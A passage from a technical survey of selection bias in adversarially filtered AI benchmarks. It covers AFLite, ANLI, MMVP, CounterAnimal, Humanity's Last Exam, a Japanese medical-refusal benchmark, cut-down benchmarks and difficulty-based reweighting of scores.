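Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable rankings. A stronger filter model leaves a larger share of examples that are too hard for any model, so all models drift towards chance. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters left every model scoring between about 35% and 45%. If 1,500 examples remain and the 18 models are spread evenly over that range, neighbouring models are about 0.6 points, or nine examples, apart. The sampling error of each score is about 1.3 points, so a different draw of examples would reorder many of the models.

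The top models had similar scores even before filtering. On the full MNLI set, the six best models were within 1.2 points of one another, and on SNLI three models tied at 92.7%. A model could therefore fall three or four places from the top because of a very small change in relative performance.

Noise can also make strong models appear to suffer from their own filter. The top model can only fall, and if filtering left the order random, it would lose eight or nine places on average. But the same noise would push some models up from the middle of the ranking. With 18 models and four datasets, the absence of any rises is hard to explain without a real family penalty. Noise also does not predict that the weakest models would improve as the filter became stronger, and it explains the varying order on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA less well because scores there stayed further from chance.

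Reporting a range of plausible ranks for each model would help readers separate noise from bias. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) did this for 15 language models on a test with 57 subjects. In 27 of the subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly have ranked in the top three, so ranking them by score would have been almost meaningless. Phang and colleagues did not publish such ranges, so it is hard to tell how many of the individual rank changes are real.

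### Examples that people disagree about

Annotators also agreed less on the examples that AFLite kept. Five people had labelled each evaluation example in MNLI and SNLI, and an example entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. Average agreement on the full MNLI set was 88.5%. It fell to 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and to 73.2% with the strongest. On SNLI it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. The examples that AFLite removed in its first round had agreement of about 90%, whichever model was used as the filter.

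An example with a three-to-two vote has 60% agreement, and one with a four-to-one vote has 80%. For the average to be 73.2%, at least a third of the remaining examples must have had three-to-two votes. In one surviving pair that Le Bras and colleagues list, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the second is "A man giving a speech". The official answer is that the second sentence does not follow from the first. Many people would disagree, and a model that gives their answer is marked wrong.

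Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, the comparison between models depends on the examples with the least certain answers.

Le Bras and colleagues appear to have calculated the same figure for SNLI, also starting from 88.1%, but they call it human performance. It fell to 77.8% under their strictest filter, compared with 62.6% for RoBERTa, and they concluded that people still do well on the filtered data. But the comparison favours people, because at least three of the five annotators had to agree with the official label. Their score therefore could not fall below 60% under any filter, while models have no such minimum. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed genuinely easy examples along with those that contain accidental cues.

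Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide. *Lost in Inference* (2024) ran this kind of test on more than 4,500 examples with 100 human labels each. The Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of that time matched the spread of human answers better than earlier models had, but two groups of people matched each other much more closely.

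### Adversarial examples written by people

Dataset creators can ask people to write new examples that fool a model instead of filtering existing ones. The writers see at once whether the model got an example wrong and can try again. ANLI, a set of inference examples, was built this way in three rounds, with BERT-Large as the filter model in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on each round.

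About half of the models scored at chance on round 1, and the stronger ones did much better. On rounds 2 and 3, most models apart from the largest DeBERTa versions scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. It repeated many of the original filter model's errors, although Phang and colleagues had trained their copy on different data. If its errors on these examples were unrelated to the filter model's, it should have done at least as well as guessing.

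The copy matters because the original model's score can be low by definition. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) points out that the BERT model used to collect round 1 has zero accuracy on it by construction. In rounds 2 and 3, the writers wrote examples against several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, and those models score low but above zero on the rounds they helped collect.

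*Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced ANLI, reported a reversed ranking. RoBERTa did worse than both BERT and XLNet on the rounds written against it, even after training on ANLI examples. On ordinary MNLI, by contrast, RoBERTa-Large leads BERT-Large by about four points in Phang and colleagues' results. *Adversarial NLI* concluded that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because they had learned from different texts.

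AdversarialQA is closer to a controlled comparison. Its creators collected three separate sets of reading questions, one each against BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and an older network called BiDAF. Stronger filter models again produced questions that were harder for all models, and there were signs that the filter model did especially badly on its own set. Only two of the filter models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models tested, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about human-written sets. New sets of this kind are expensive because people must write new examples for every filter model.

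### Image models and newer language models

Nearly all of the 18 models were encoders, which turn text into features for a classifier. Phang and colleagues left out models that generate text, such as GPT-3, and models that are not transformers. The family penalty could be larger or smaller for today's chatbots, which learn from much more varied data and often answer without training on the task.

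No one seems to have published the same comparison for image classifiers, with every filter model paired with every tested model. The closest evidence is that CLIP and AlexNet reverse their ranking between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, but those two sets also contain different photographs, so the filter may not be the only cause.

Studies of newer language models have mostly tested a milder kind of filtering. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) used seven models from different organisations and removed most of the questions that all seven answered correctly with high confidence. It also removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven could answer from the options alone. This cut three question sets by 34% to 69% and lowered scores considerably, but the ranking of 29 models barely changed, with a Kendall's tau between 0.95 and 0.98 (1 means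 the rankings are identical).

This stability follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose three models answer 900, 880 and 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and all three are right on the same 700. Without those 700, they have 200, 180 and 150 right answers out of 300, or 67%, 60% and 50%. Each model loses the same number of right answers, so the order cannot change, and the leader's advantage grows from 2 percentage points to almost 7. AFLite instead removes questions that can be predicted from one model's features, so some models lose more right answers than others.

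Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, found similar stability for models that answer questions about images. One of their filters removed questions on which 12 models from five companies averaged above 90%. Together with filters for faulty questions and for questions that models could answer without the image, it cut the pool by 69%. The average score of 27 models fell by about a fifth, but the rankings before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.98. The opposite rule would have been riskier, because human checks found that 27.8% of the 695 original questions that all 12 models failed were defective.

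Neither study shows whether a different set of filter models would have produced the same ranking. The SMART researchers repeated their filtering with random groups of four, five and six of the seven models, but they reported only how many questions each group removed. On MMLU, a large test of school and professional knowledge, the share of questions removed rose from 43% with all seven models to about 50% with four. Most of the additional questions are ones that at least one omitted model answered incorrectly or with low confidence, so removing them could change that model's rank.

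## Do the same biases appear in vision-language and language benchmarks?

The same biases appear in vision-language and language benchmarks where researchers have published enough results to check. When a different model sorted a set of animal photographs, the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models reversed. Several methods predict a full benchmark score from 50 questions using earlier models' answers. For stronger new models, five of these methods miss by about 13 to 17 points, compared with less than 5 for a random sample. Selection has probably also shifted scores on an exam made of questions that leading models failed and on a medical test made of requests that models refused, but the published results are not enough to measure the shift.

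### Image pairs that look alike to CLIP

Multimodal assistants are language models that also accept images. Many use CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested whether assistants fail on images that this encoder represents badly.

The researchers searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs of images that are nearly identical to CLIP ViT-L/14 but clearly different to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

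The Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP) contains 150 of these pairs and 300 questions about visible details, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got both questions right for at least 91% of the pairs. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Bard scored below 25%.

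A model can score below chance without having learned something false. If it can't tell two images apart, it will usually give the same answer for both, and when it does, it fails any pair whose correct answers differ. It could score close to zero on pairs even though half of its individual answers are right.

The selection rule puts assistants built on CLIP at a disadvantage and favours DINOv2, because MMVP includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP separates poorly. This affects the evidence for the remedy that *Eyes Wide Shut?* proposes, which is to mix DINOv2's features into LLaVA. LLaVA's MMVP score rose until DINOv2 supplied about 75% of the mix, while its ability to follow instructions declined. DINOv2 may well capture details that CLIP misses, but some gain on MMVP was likely even if neither encoder is better overall. A fairer test would also include pairs that CLIP separates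 and DINOv2 does not.

The researchers also gave ten CLIP-type models a simpler task, matching two images to two descriptions. The test has 135 pairs, 15 for each of nine kinds of visual detail. The CLIP model used as the filter scored 19.3%, the lowest of the ten. MetaCLIP, which has the same architecture but different training data, scored 23.7%, a difference of six pairs that could easily be due to chance. The best model scored 39.3%, too large a lead to be chance, but it is bigger and has higher ImageNet accuracy, so its lead may have little to do with the filter.

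Across the nine kinds of detail, CLIP's scores had a correlation above 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder. The researchers conclude that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the assistants. This is plausible, but with nine data points a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation could also arise because some details, such as orientation, are hard for any model.

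### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that most robustness tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models and could therefore overstate CLIP's robustness. They instead built a test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's weaknesses.

The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with a filter model, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION400M, which is a large collection of captioned web images. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy for it varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. For polar bears, the easy background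 is snow (97.6% accuracy) and the hard one is grass (70.9%). The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

The main result is the drop in accuracy from the easy to the hard group, which is meant to show how much a model relies on the background. Accuracy generally dropped less for ImageNet-trained models than for CLIP models of similar size. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, makes the broad claim that ImageNet models are "more robust than CLIPs", while the paper limits the claim to the features that CounterAnimal captures. The paper also states that the researchers wanted a construction "effectively biased towards CLIP configurations" to expose what CLIP had learned.

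The CounterAnimal paper's appendix contains a companion set, CounterAnimal-I, with partly different backgrounds. The paper apparently sorted this set with an ImageNet-trained model, most likely ResNet-50, which has the largest drop on it. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

| Architecture | Training | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP on LAION400M (filter model for CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
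| ViT-B/32 | CLIP by OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP by OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP by OpenAI | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |

For all three architectures, the CLIP version drops more on CounterAnimal and the ImageNet version drops more on CounterAnimal-I. With ResNet-50, CLIP goes from 8 points worse to 9 points better. This reversal is stronger evidence than the one between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, because both versions of CounterAnimal seem to use the same source and procedure. CounterAnimal therefore can't show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet-trained models do.

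It is more informative about CLIP models as a group. All 28 that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard photographs, by 7 to 30 points, so the photographs reveal weaknesses that many CLIP models share. But the 30-point drop, which was for the model used to filter the photographs, is inflated, since three other CLIP models with the same architecture and input size dropped by 22 to 24 points.

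Chance in the selection probably explains part of that difference. Each animal has an average of about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs. At an accuracy near 50%, the gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 6 points, so an animal could pass the 5-point threshold by chance, especially if the researchers compared several backgrounds. For a few animals, some other CLIP models did better on the hard group than the easy one, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the filter model.

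CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, and the filter used a single wording, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When the researchers averaged over 80 wordings, the filter model's drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that the selection had overfitted to the wording more than to the model. But the drops of the three similar CLIP models also fell, to between 17 and 20 points, so the filter model's drop was still at least 3 points larger than any of theirs.

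Later studies cast doubt on whether backgrounds cause the drops at all. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) retested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that uses masks to separate an object from its surroundings. The gap barely changed for two strong models, staying at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead attributes the drops to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar classes. For example, sorting vulture photos by whether the bird is in the sky or in a tree also sorts them by pose and distance.

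*From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP with linear classifiers on misleading images, which the researchers found partly by examining CLIP's internal features. CLIP was misled less by false visual cues, but it did worse with ambiguous class names (such as "crane") and with writing in the picture. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that CLIP relies more on false cues.

### Questions that leading models failed

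*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of difficult questions for language models, selected by a rule similar to ImageNet-A's. Reviewers had to discard every exact-answer question that a model had answered correctly. They also had to check by hand that the model had failed, because automatic matching sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. Leading models of the time scored low at launch partly because questions that models could answer had been removed.

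Newer models score much higher, but this alone does not show selection bias. Real progress would raise scores, as it does on unfiltered tests, and scores would also rise if the questions had leaked into training data. Even the model used to filter the questions would score higher on a retest without any changes to it, because of regression to the mean.

As with ImageNet-A, separating these explanations requires an unfiltered sample, in this case a random sample of all the submitted questions. Suppose a new model leads an old model used to filter the questions by 35 points on the exam and by 12 points on that sample. The exam would then overstate the new model's lead on the submitted questions by 23 points. If the two leads were equal, selection would have added nothing. Leakage would need a separate check, for example with new questions written to the same standard.

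Wrong reference answers are easier to demonstrate. As with mislabelled photographs, a question with a wrong answer passes the filter unless a model gives the same wrong answer. Review was too quick to catch them all. It was estimated to take three to five minutes per question, and reviewers could approve a question without checking its answer if checking would take more than five minutes.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's text-only physics questions that have exact answers and require several steps of reasoning. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. A model that solved all 99 would therefore score about 84%, unless it matched some of the wrong answers. Some questions also had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue assumes a limit of 10 million load cycles, although one million is an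 equally standard choice. If the 99 were a random sample, the exam's true error rate would probably be between 10% and 25%, but physics questions of this kind may not be typical of the exam.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the exam across subjects. Plain errors made up 89.4% of the answer faults in mathematics, 97.2% in biology and medicine, and 71.4% in chemistry. These percentages are shares of the answer faults, not error rates for the whole exam. In one medical question, the reference answer placed the damage causing an eye-muscle palsy in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain.

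Faults can be much more common among a benchmark's hardest questions than among its easy ones. For the bioengineering benchmark *BioEVAL* (2026), experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the hard questions but only 5 of the easy ones. Most of the 16 needed revision rather than removal, so the faults may often have been minor. Still, a team that kept only the hardest questions would have kept mostly questions that needed to be revised or removed.

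### Requests that models refused

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered in the opposite direction for *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether language models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They kept requests that models had handled well, so the model families used in the filter may score too high, as models can on a correct-only subset.

Five language models wrote 3,350 harmful requests based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Five other models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, responded to them. The researchers kept the 1,935 requests (58%) that at least two of the five refused, identifying refusals by phrases such as "I cannot answer". Other models turned these requests into longer conversations that start harmlessly and become more explicit. The final test has 2,345 conversations of three turns each, and two language models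 score every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

To check for bias, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three general models from other families.

| Family | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Control group (Grok-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2) | 3 | 6.17 |

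The 15 models average about 7.3, or 1.1 points above the control group, but a test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.30). The researchers conclude that Claude and GPT score high because they are safer, since systematic bias should have raised all five families' scores above the control group's.

A biased filter could also produce high scores for two families and ordinary scores for three. Suppose the pool has 100 requests and the filter keeps those that at least two of the five families refuse. Family X refuses 60, family Y refuses 50, and the other three refuse none. If X and Y have 45 refusals in common, the filter keeps only those 45 requests. X's refusal rate rises from 60% to 100% and Y's from 50% to 100%, while the other families stay at zero. The rule mainly raises the scores of families that refuse often. The real effect should be smaller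 than in this example, because the benchmark uses longer conversations and mostly tests other versions of the models.

The control group is also so small that the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence against an advantage. With 15 models against 3, the filtering families would have to score higher in at least 40 of the 45 possible pairings to reach the usual 5% threshold. The researchers' own 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, which just excludes zero and allows anything from almost no advantage to a very large one. They also report that without Claude and GPT, the filtering families score 5.96, below the control group. But removing the two highest-scoring families because they score high will hide an advantage whatever its cause.

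Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that both served as a filter and appeared in the test. The researchers take its score of 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36, as evidence against bias. This evidence is weak because Opus is the stronger model and may have scored higher under any filter.

The other check compared each family's scores on conversations written by its own models with its scores on those written by other families, after adjusting for each model's and each question's average score. Claude did 1.11 points worse on its own family's conversations, while Gemini and Qwen showed no clear difference. But this check tests the effect of who wrote the conversations and leaves the effect of who filtered the requests untested. A ceiling effect could also explain Claude's result. Claude has little room to lead on the mildest conversations, where every model scores high, so it would appear to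 do worse on them whoever wrote them.

Even a much larger control group would not isolate the filter's effect, because families differ in safety for reasons unrelated to the filter. Isolating it would require each group's score on conversations built from a random sample of all 3,350 requests, and those scores are missing. If the filtering families led by 0.8 points on that sample and by 1.1 points on the filtered test, the filter would account for 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain and suggest using people or unrelated models to validate the questions.

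### Benchmarks cut to a few items

Running a large model on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers have looked for small sets of questions that predict the full score. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues reported that 100 curated questions are enough to estimate accuracy on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. Such methods use earlier models' answers to choose the questions, to estimate the full score from a new model's answers, or both.

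Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including ImageNet, each with full results for at least 84 models. The methods used every answer from some models, called source models, but only 50 answers from each new model. In one setting, the researchers divided the models at random. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the top 30%, which is closer to how people use benchmarks when a better model comes out. The table shows the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

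| Method | Random division | Stronger new models | Stronger new models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clustered items, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

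A plain average of random items is equally accurate whether the new models resemble the source models or are stronger, because it ignores the source models. Regression does much better when the new models are similar and much worse when they are stronger. Using 200 items instead of 50 more than halves the plain average's error, but regression on random items still misses by 11 points. In the same way, more data reduces sampling error but not selection bias.

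The regression fails even with random items, so the choice of items is not the main cause. It was fitted to weak models, and the relationship between answers to 50 questions and full scores is different for strong ones. Suppose the source models average 40%, and the regression captures only 70% of a new model's lead over them. A model that really scores 80% would then get an estimate of 68%.

The clustered method better isolates the effect of item choice. It groups items on which the source models behaved alike, tests one item from each group and weights it by the group's size, without using regression. When the new models are stronger, its error grows from 4.9 to 5.6 points with 50 items and from 3.2 to 3.4 points with 200. Using weaker models to choose items therefore seems to add less than a point of bias on average, though the bias could be larger for an unusual model.

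The most reliable method is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which uses earlier models without depending on them. It draws n of the N questions at random and predicts the new model's result on every question from the source models' answers. The estimate is

average on the n tested questions + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction for the untested questions − average prediction for the tested ones).

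Suppose a new model gets 70% on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the predictions average 66% for those 50 and 62% for the other 950. The sample seems slightly easy, so the estimate falls to 70 + 0.95 × (62 − 66) = 66.2%. If the predictions are uninformative, the two averages are about equal and the estimate stays close to 70%.

AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but only by an average of 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. It became less accurate for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from the source models' pattern. A simple alternative is to test on more random questions. With 100, the plain average was off by 3.1 points for stronger models, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that no method beats a random sample twice the size, even when old and new models are similar. Their own averages don't support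 this, because the two regression methods had errors of 2.9 and 2.7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the test with newer methods, using weak models to predict the top 30%. A plain random sample beat every method except AIPW on all four measures of accuracy and ranking, and was not clearly worse than AIPW on any of them.

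The evidence is strongest for cut-down benchmarks, because researchers can check every estimate against the full benchmark. The reversal between the two versions of CounterAnimal is also hard to explain without the filter. For MMVP, the exam and the medical test, the selection rules make a bias plausible, but nobody seems to have published scores on the image pairs, questions and requests that were left out.

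## Can a score on the original distribution be recovered from a filtered test set?

Researchers can recover the original score if they know how difficult each image is, the filtered set still covers every level of difficulty, and its images at each level are a random sample of that level. In a test on three image datasets, estimates that broadly met these conditions came within one percentage point of the measured scores. ImageNet-A and other test sets that keep only a model's failures don't meet these conditions, so no reweighting can turn a score on those sets into a score on ordinary photographs.

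### Benchmarks built on earlier failures

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) introduced the term "adversarial benchmark contamination" for the bias that arises when researchers select or create examples to be hard. Their example is a self-driving car tested on the journeys people made last year. If extra difficult journeys are added to the test set but people still make the same journeys as before, a plain average over the set no longer estimates how well the car will drive.

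The bias can also compound from one benchmark to the next. When researchers pick hard examples from the failures of earlier systems, the new benchmark depends on which systems existed at the time. Developers then train and tune new systems on that benchmark, and the failures of those systems go into the next benchmark. Suppose a filter model often misses small objects. Developers could score higher on a benchmark made of its failures by making their systems better at recognising small objects, even if these are rare in the photographs that people want to classify.

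Benchmarks have also needed replacing more often. According to Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, models took 15 years to surpass people on MNIST's handwritten digits, six years on ImageNet, and one year on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Sung (2025) warns that adversarial datasets can become obsolete as models improve, and proposes a measure of how adversarial a dataset still is, based on the abilities of both people and models.

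### Reweighting by difficulty

A model's score can fall because the model got worse or because the test got harder. To separate the two, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues sort the examples into difficulty levels. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing example x, and let r(x) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the sum of p(x)·r(x) over all examples. For an example at difficulty level h, p(x) equals p(h)·p(x|h), the share of examples at that level times the probability of drawing x within it. Grouping the sum by level gives

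score = Σ p(h)·a(h), with a(h) = Σ p(x|h)·r(x).

Here a(h) is the model's accuracy at level h, and these accuracies form its difficulty curve. If filtering changes only p(h), the curve stays the same.

Suppose a model classifies 95% of easy images, 70% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones correctly.

| Test set | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 60% | 30% | 10% | 81% |
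| Filtered images | 20% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

The score drops by 26 points although the model hasn't changed. Someone who has only the filtered images can still measure the three accuracies and weight them by the original shares, which gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 81%. Pollsters make the same kind of correction when a sample contains too many people of one age group.

### Three datasets and two networks

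Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the correction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They used a random quarter of each dataset as the original distribution and took additional hard images from the rest. They measured an image's difficulty as the average error of earlier systems on it, using the same data as *When AI Difficulty Is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues, 2022). There were 1,000 systems for MNIST, 449 for Fashion-MNIST and 156 for CIFAR-10, according to the technical appendix, *Further Details on Examining Adversarial Evaluation*. The researchers divided the difficulty scale into five levels of equal width.

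They then built three adversarial versions of each dataset, all the same size as the original quarter:

- The simple set is half a random sample of the original quarter and half the hardest images from the rest.
- The balanced set is built the same way, but its added hard images include the same number from each class.
- The double set also adds the hardest images, but takes its other half from the original quarter after removing the easiest images.

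The researchers trained a convolutional network and a simple fully connected network on each version and repeated every test 20 times. The convolutional network trained on the simple version of CIFAR-10 scored 69.05% on that version and 76.69% on the original distribution. Reweighting its result on the simple version by difficulty gave an estimate of 76.42% for the original distribution, 0.27 points too low. The measured score varied by about one point between repetitions, so an average over 20 repetitions could easily be off by a quarter of a point.

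The table gives the error of every estimate in percentage points (estimated minus measured score).

| Dataset and network | Simple set | Balanced set | Double set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | +0.03 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | −0.61 | +0.84 | −0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.76 | +3.78 | −0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.27 | +1.42 | −0.56 |
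| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.26 | +0.97 | +0.45 |

The formula's good results on the simple set are reassuring but expected, because the set's images came from the same datasets as the original images and the researchers knew the difficulty of each. The formula could fail only if five difficulty levels were too coarse. Five of the six estimates are slightly low, possibly because the researchers added the hardest images first. If they used only part of a level, the added images would have been harder than average for that level.

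The largest error is on the balanced version of Fashion-MNIST, where the estimate was 78.75% and the measured score was 74.97%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of almost four points, since the standard error of the measured average is about half a point.

### Training on hard images

Filtering can also change the model if developers train on the filtered images. Reweighting can show how much of a drop in score comes from this training and how much from a harder test, but it doesn't undo the training's effect. The table shows both networks' results on CIFAR-10.

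| Network | Trained and tested on original | Trained on simple set, tested on original | Trained and tested on simple set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 77.11% | 76.69% | 69.05% |
| Fully connected | 43.24% | 33.84% | 26.60% |

The convolutional network's score falls by 8.1 points from the first column to the last. The harder test accounts for 7.6 of those points, so the network is almost as good on ordinary images as before. The fully connected network loses 16.6 points, and 9.4 of those come from training, which made it worse at the original task. Size can't explain the difference, because the two networks have about the same number of parameters (2.4 and 2.5 million).

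Removing easy images from the training set lowered accuracy on original images further. The fully connected network trained on the double set scored 24.49% on them, while the convolutional network scored 75.43%. The difficulty curves show that networks trained on extra hard images usually did better at the hardest one or two levels and worse at the others. With the double set, accuracy dropped sharply at the easiest level in almost every case, because the networks had seen few or no such images in training.

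Wrong labels among the hard images are probably not the main cause. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that most human votes contradict the official label for about 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. If the same share applies to the 45,000 images from which the researchers took the hard ones, about 360 have wrong labels. Even if all 360 were among the 7,500 added images, less than 5% of the added images would be mislabeled.

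Language models show a similar pattern. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided six question sets into ten difficulty levels each and trained seven models on one level at a time. The gains were largest on questions about as hard as the training questions and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes training made a model worse. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions did worse on the easy ones.

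### When the chosen images are not a random sample

The balanced set shows that the estimate can be wrong when selection changes the mix of images within a level. In Fashion-MNIST, shirts make up much of the hardest level and trousers are mostly easy. Suppose the hardest level is originally 80% shirts and 20% trousers, and a network classifies 30% of those shirts and 70% of those trousers correctly. Its accuracy at that level is 38%, but it would be 50% with equal numbers of each. If the level makes up a fifth of the original images, this difference would make the estimated overall accuracy 2.4 points too high. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also suspect that class imbalance within the levels caused the error.

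Using new image sources and selecting images by hand cause the same problem on a larger scale, and ImageNet-A involved both. A photo of a distant dragonfly from iNaturalist and a photo of an oddly lit one from ImageNet may fool the same share of models, but a new model could recognise one and not the other. Giving each ImageNet-A photo the same weight as ImageNet images of equal difficulty would therefore treat different kinds of picture as interchangeable.

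ImageNet-A also appears to have a smaller share of wrong labels than the ImageNet images that pass its filter. Guo applied the filter to the 10,000 ImageNet validation images of the same 200 classes and found that 24.1% of the surviving images had a wrong label. In a blind check of ImageNet-A, one annotator estimated the share at about 10%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. The comparison is loose because the photographs come from different sources, but the hand selection probably removed many bad labels. This makes ImageNet-A a better test of recognition, but its scores are a worse guide to accuracy on ImageNet, whose hard images still include the bad labels.

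The effect is largest among the hardest images. All 66 classifiers in Guo's main group failed on 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. If a model got 40% of the correctly labelled images in this group right and all the mislabelled ones wrong, removing the mislabelled images would raise its accuracy on the group from about 16% to 40%. A team that removed them could still reweight its results, but the reweighted results would apply to an ImageNet without those labelling errors.

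A filter model can break the random-sample condition even if nobody adds or removes images by hand. Suppose researchers measure difficulty with many models but keep only the test images that one filter model misses. At the medium level, a relative of the filter model might classify 70% of all images correctly but only 40% of those the filter model missed. Correcting for difficulty therefore doesn't remove the family penalty. Reweighting with the 40% figure would give 72% instead of 81% in the earlier example, even if the accuracies at the other two levels were right.

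### When a level is missing

Removing every image that a model classifies correctly can leave no images in the easy levels. In the earlier example, the medium and hard images contribute 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 24 points to the original score. If the easy images are all missing, their contribution could be anything from 0 to 60 points, so the original score could be between 24% and 84%.

A model that does well on hard images won't necessarily get nearly all the easy ones right, as the fully connected network's results on CIFAR-10 show. Kordi and colleagues give the same warning about language models tested only on very hard questions.

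The double set has no images at the easiest level either, yet Mehrbakhsh and colleagues report recovered scores within 0.65 points of the measured ones. They don't explain where the accuracy for the missing level came from, so these results can't show that the method works without easy images.

A level with only a few images causes a milder version of the problem. If n(h) is the number of test images at level h, the standard error of the recovered score is

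√(Σ p(h)²·a(h)(1 − a(h))/n(h)).

With 200 easy, 300 medium and 500 hard images, this is about 1.2 points in the earlier example. With 20 easy, 180 medium and 800 hard images, it rises to 3.1 points, because only 20 images represent 60% of the original distribution.

### Difficulty depends on the models that measure it

Most datasets don't include a measure of difficulty, so researchers usually estimate it from the errors of a group of models. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say this group should include only models built with techniques that predate the benchmark's adversarial changes. Later models may have learned from the hard images, which would make those images look easier than they used to.

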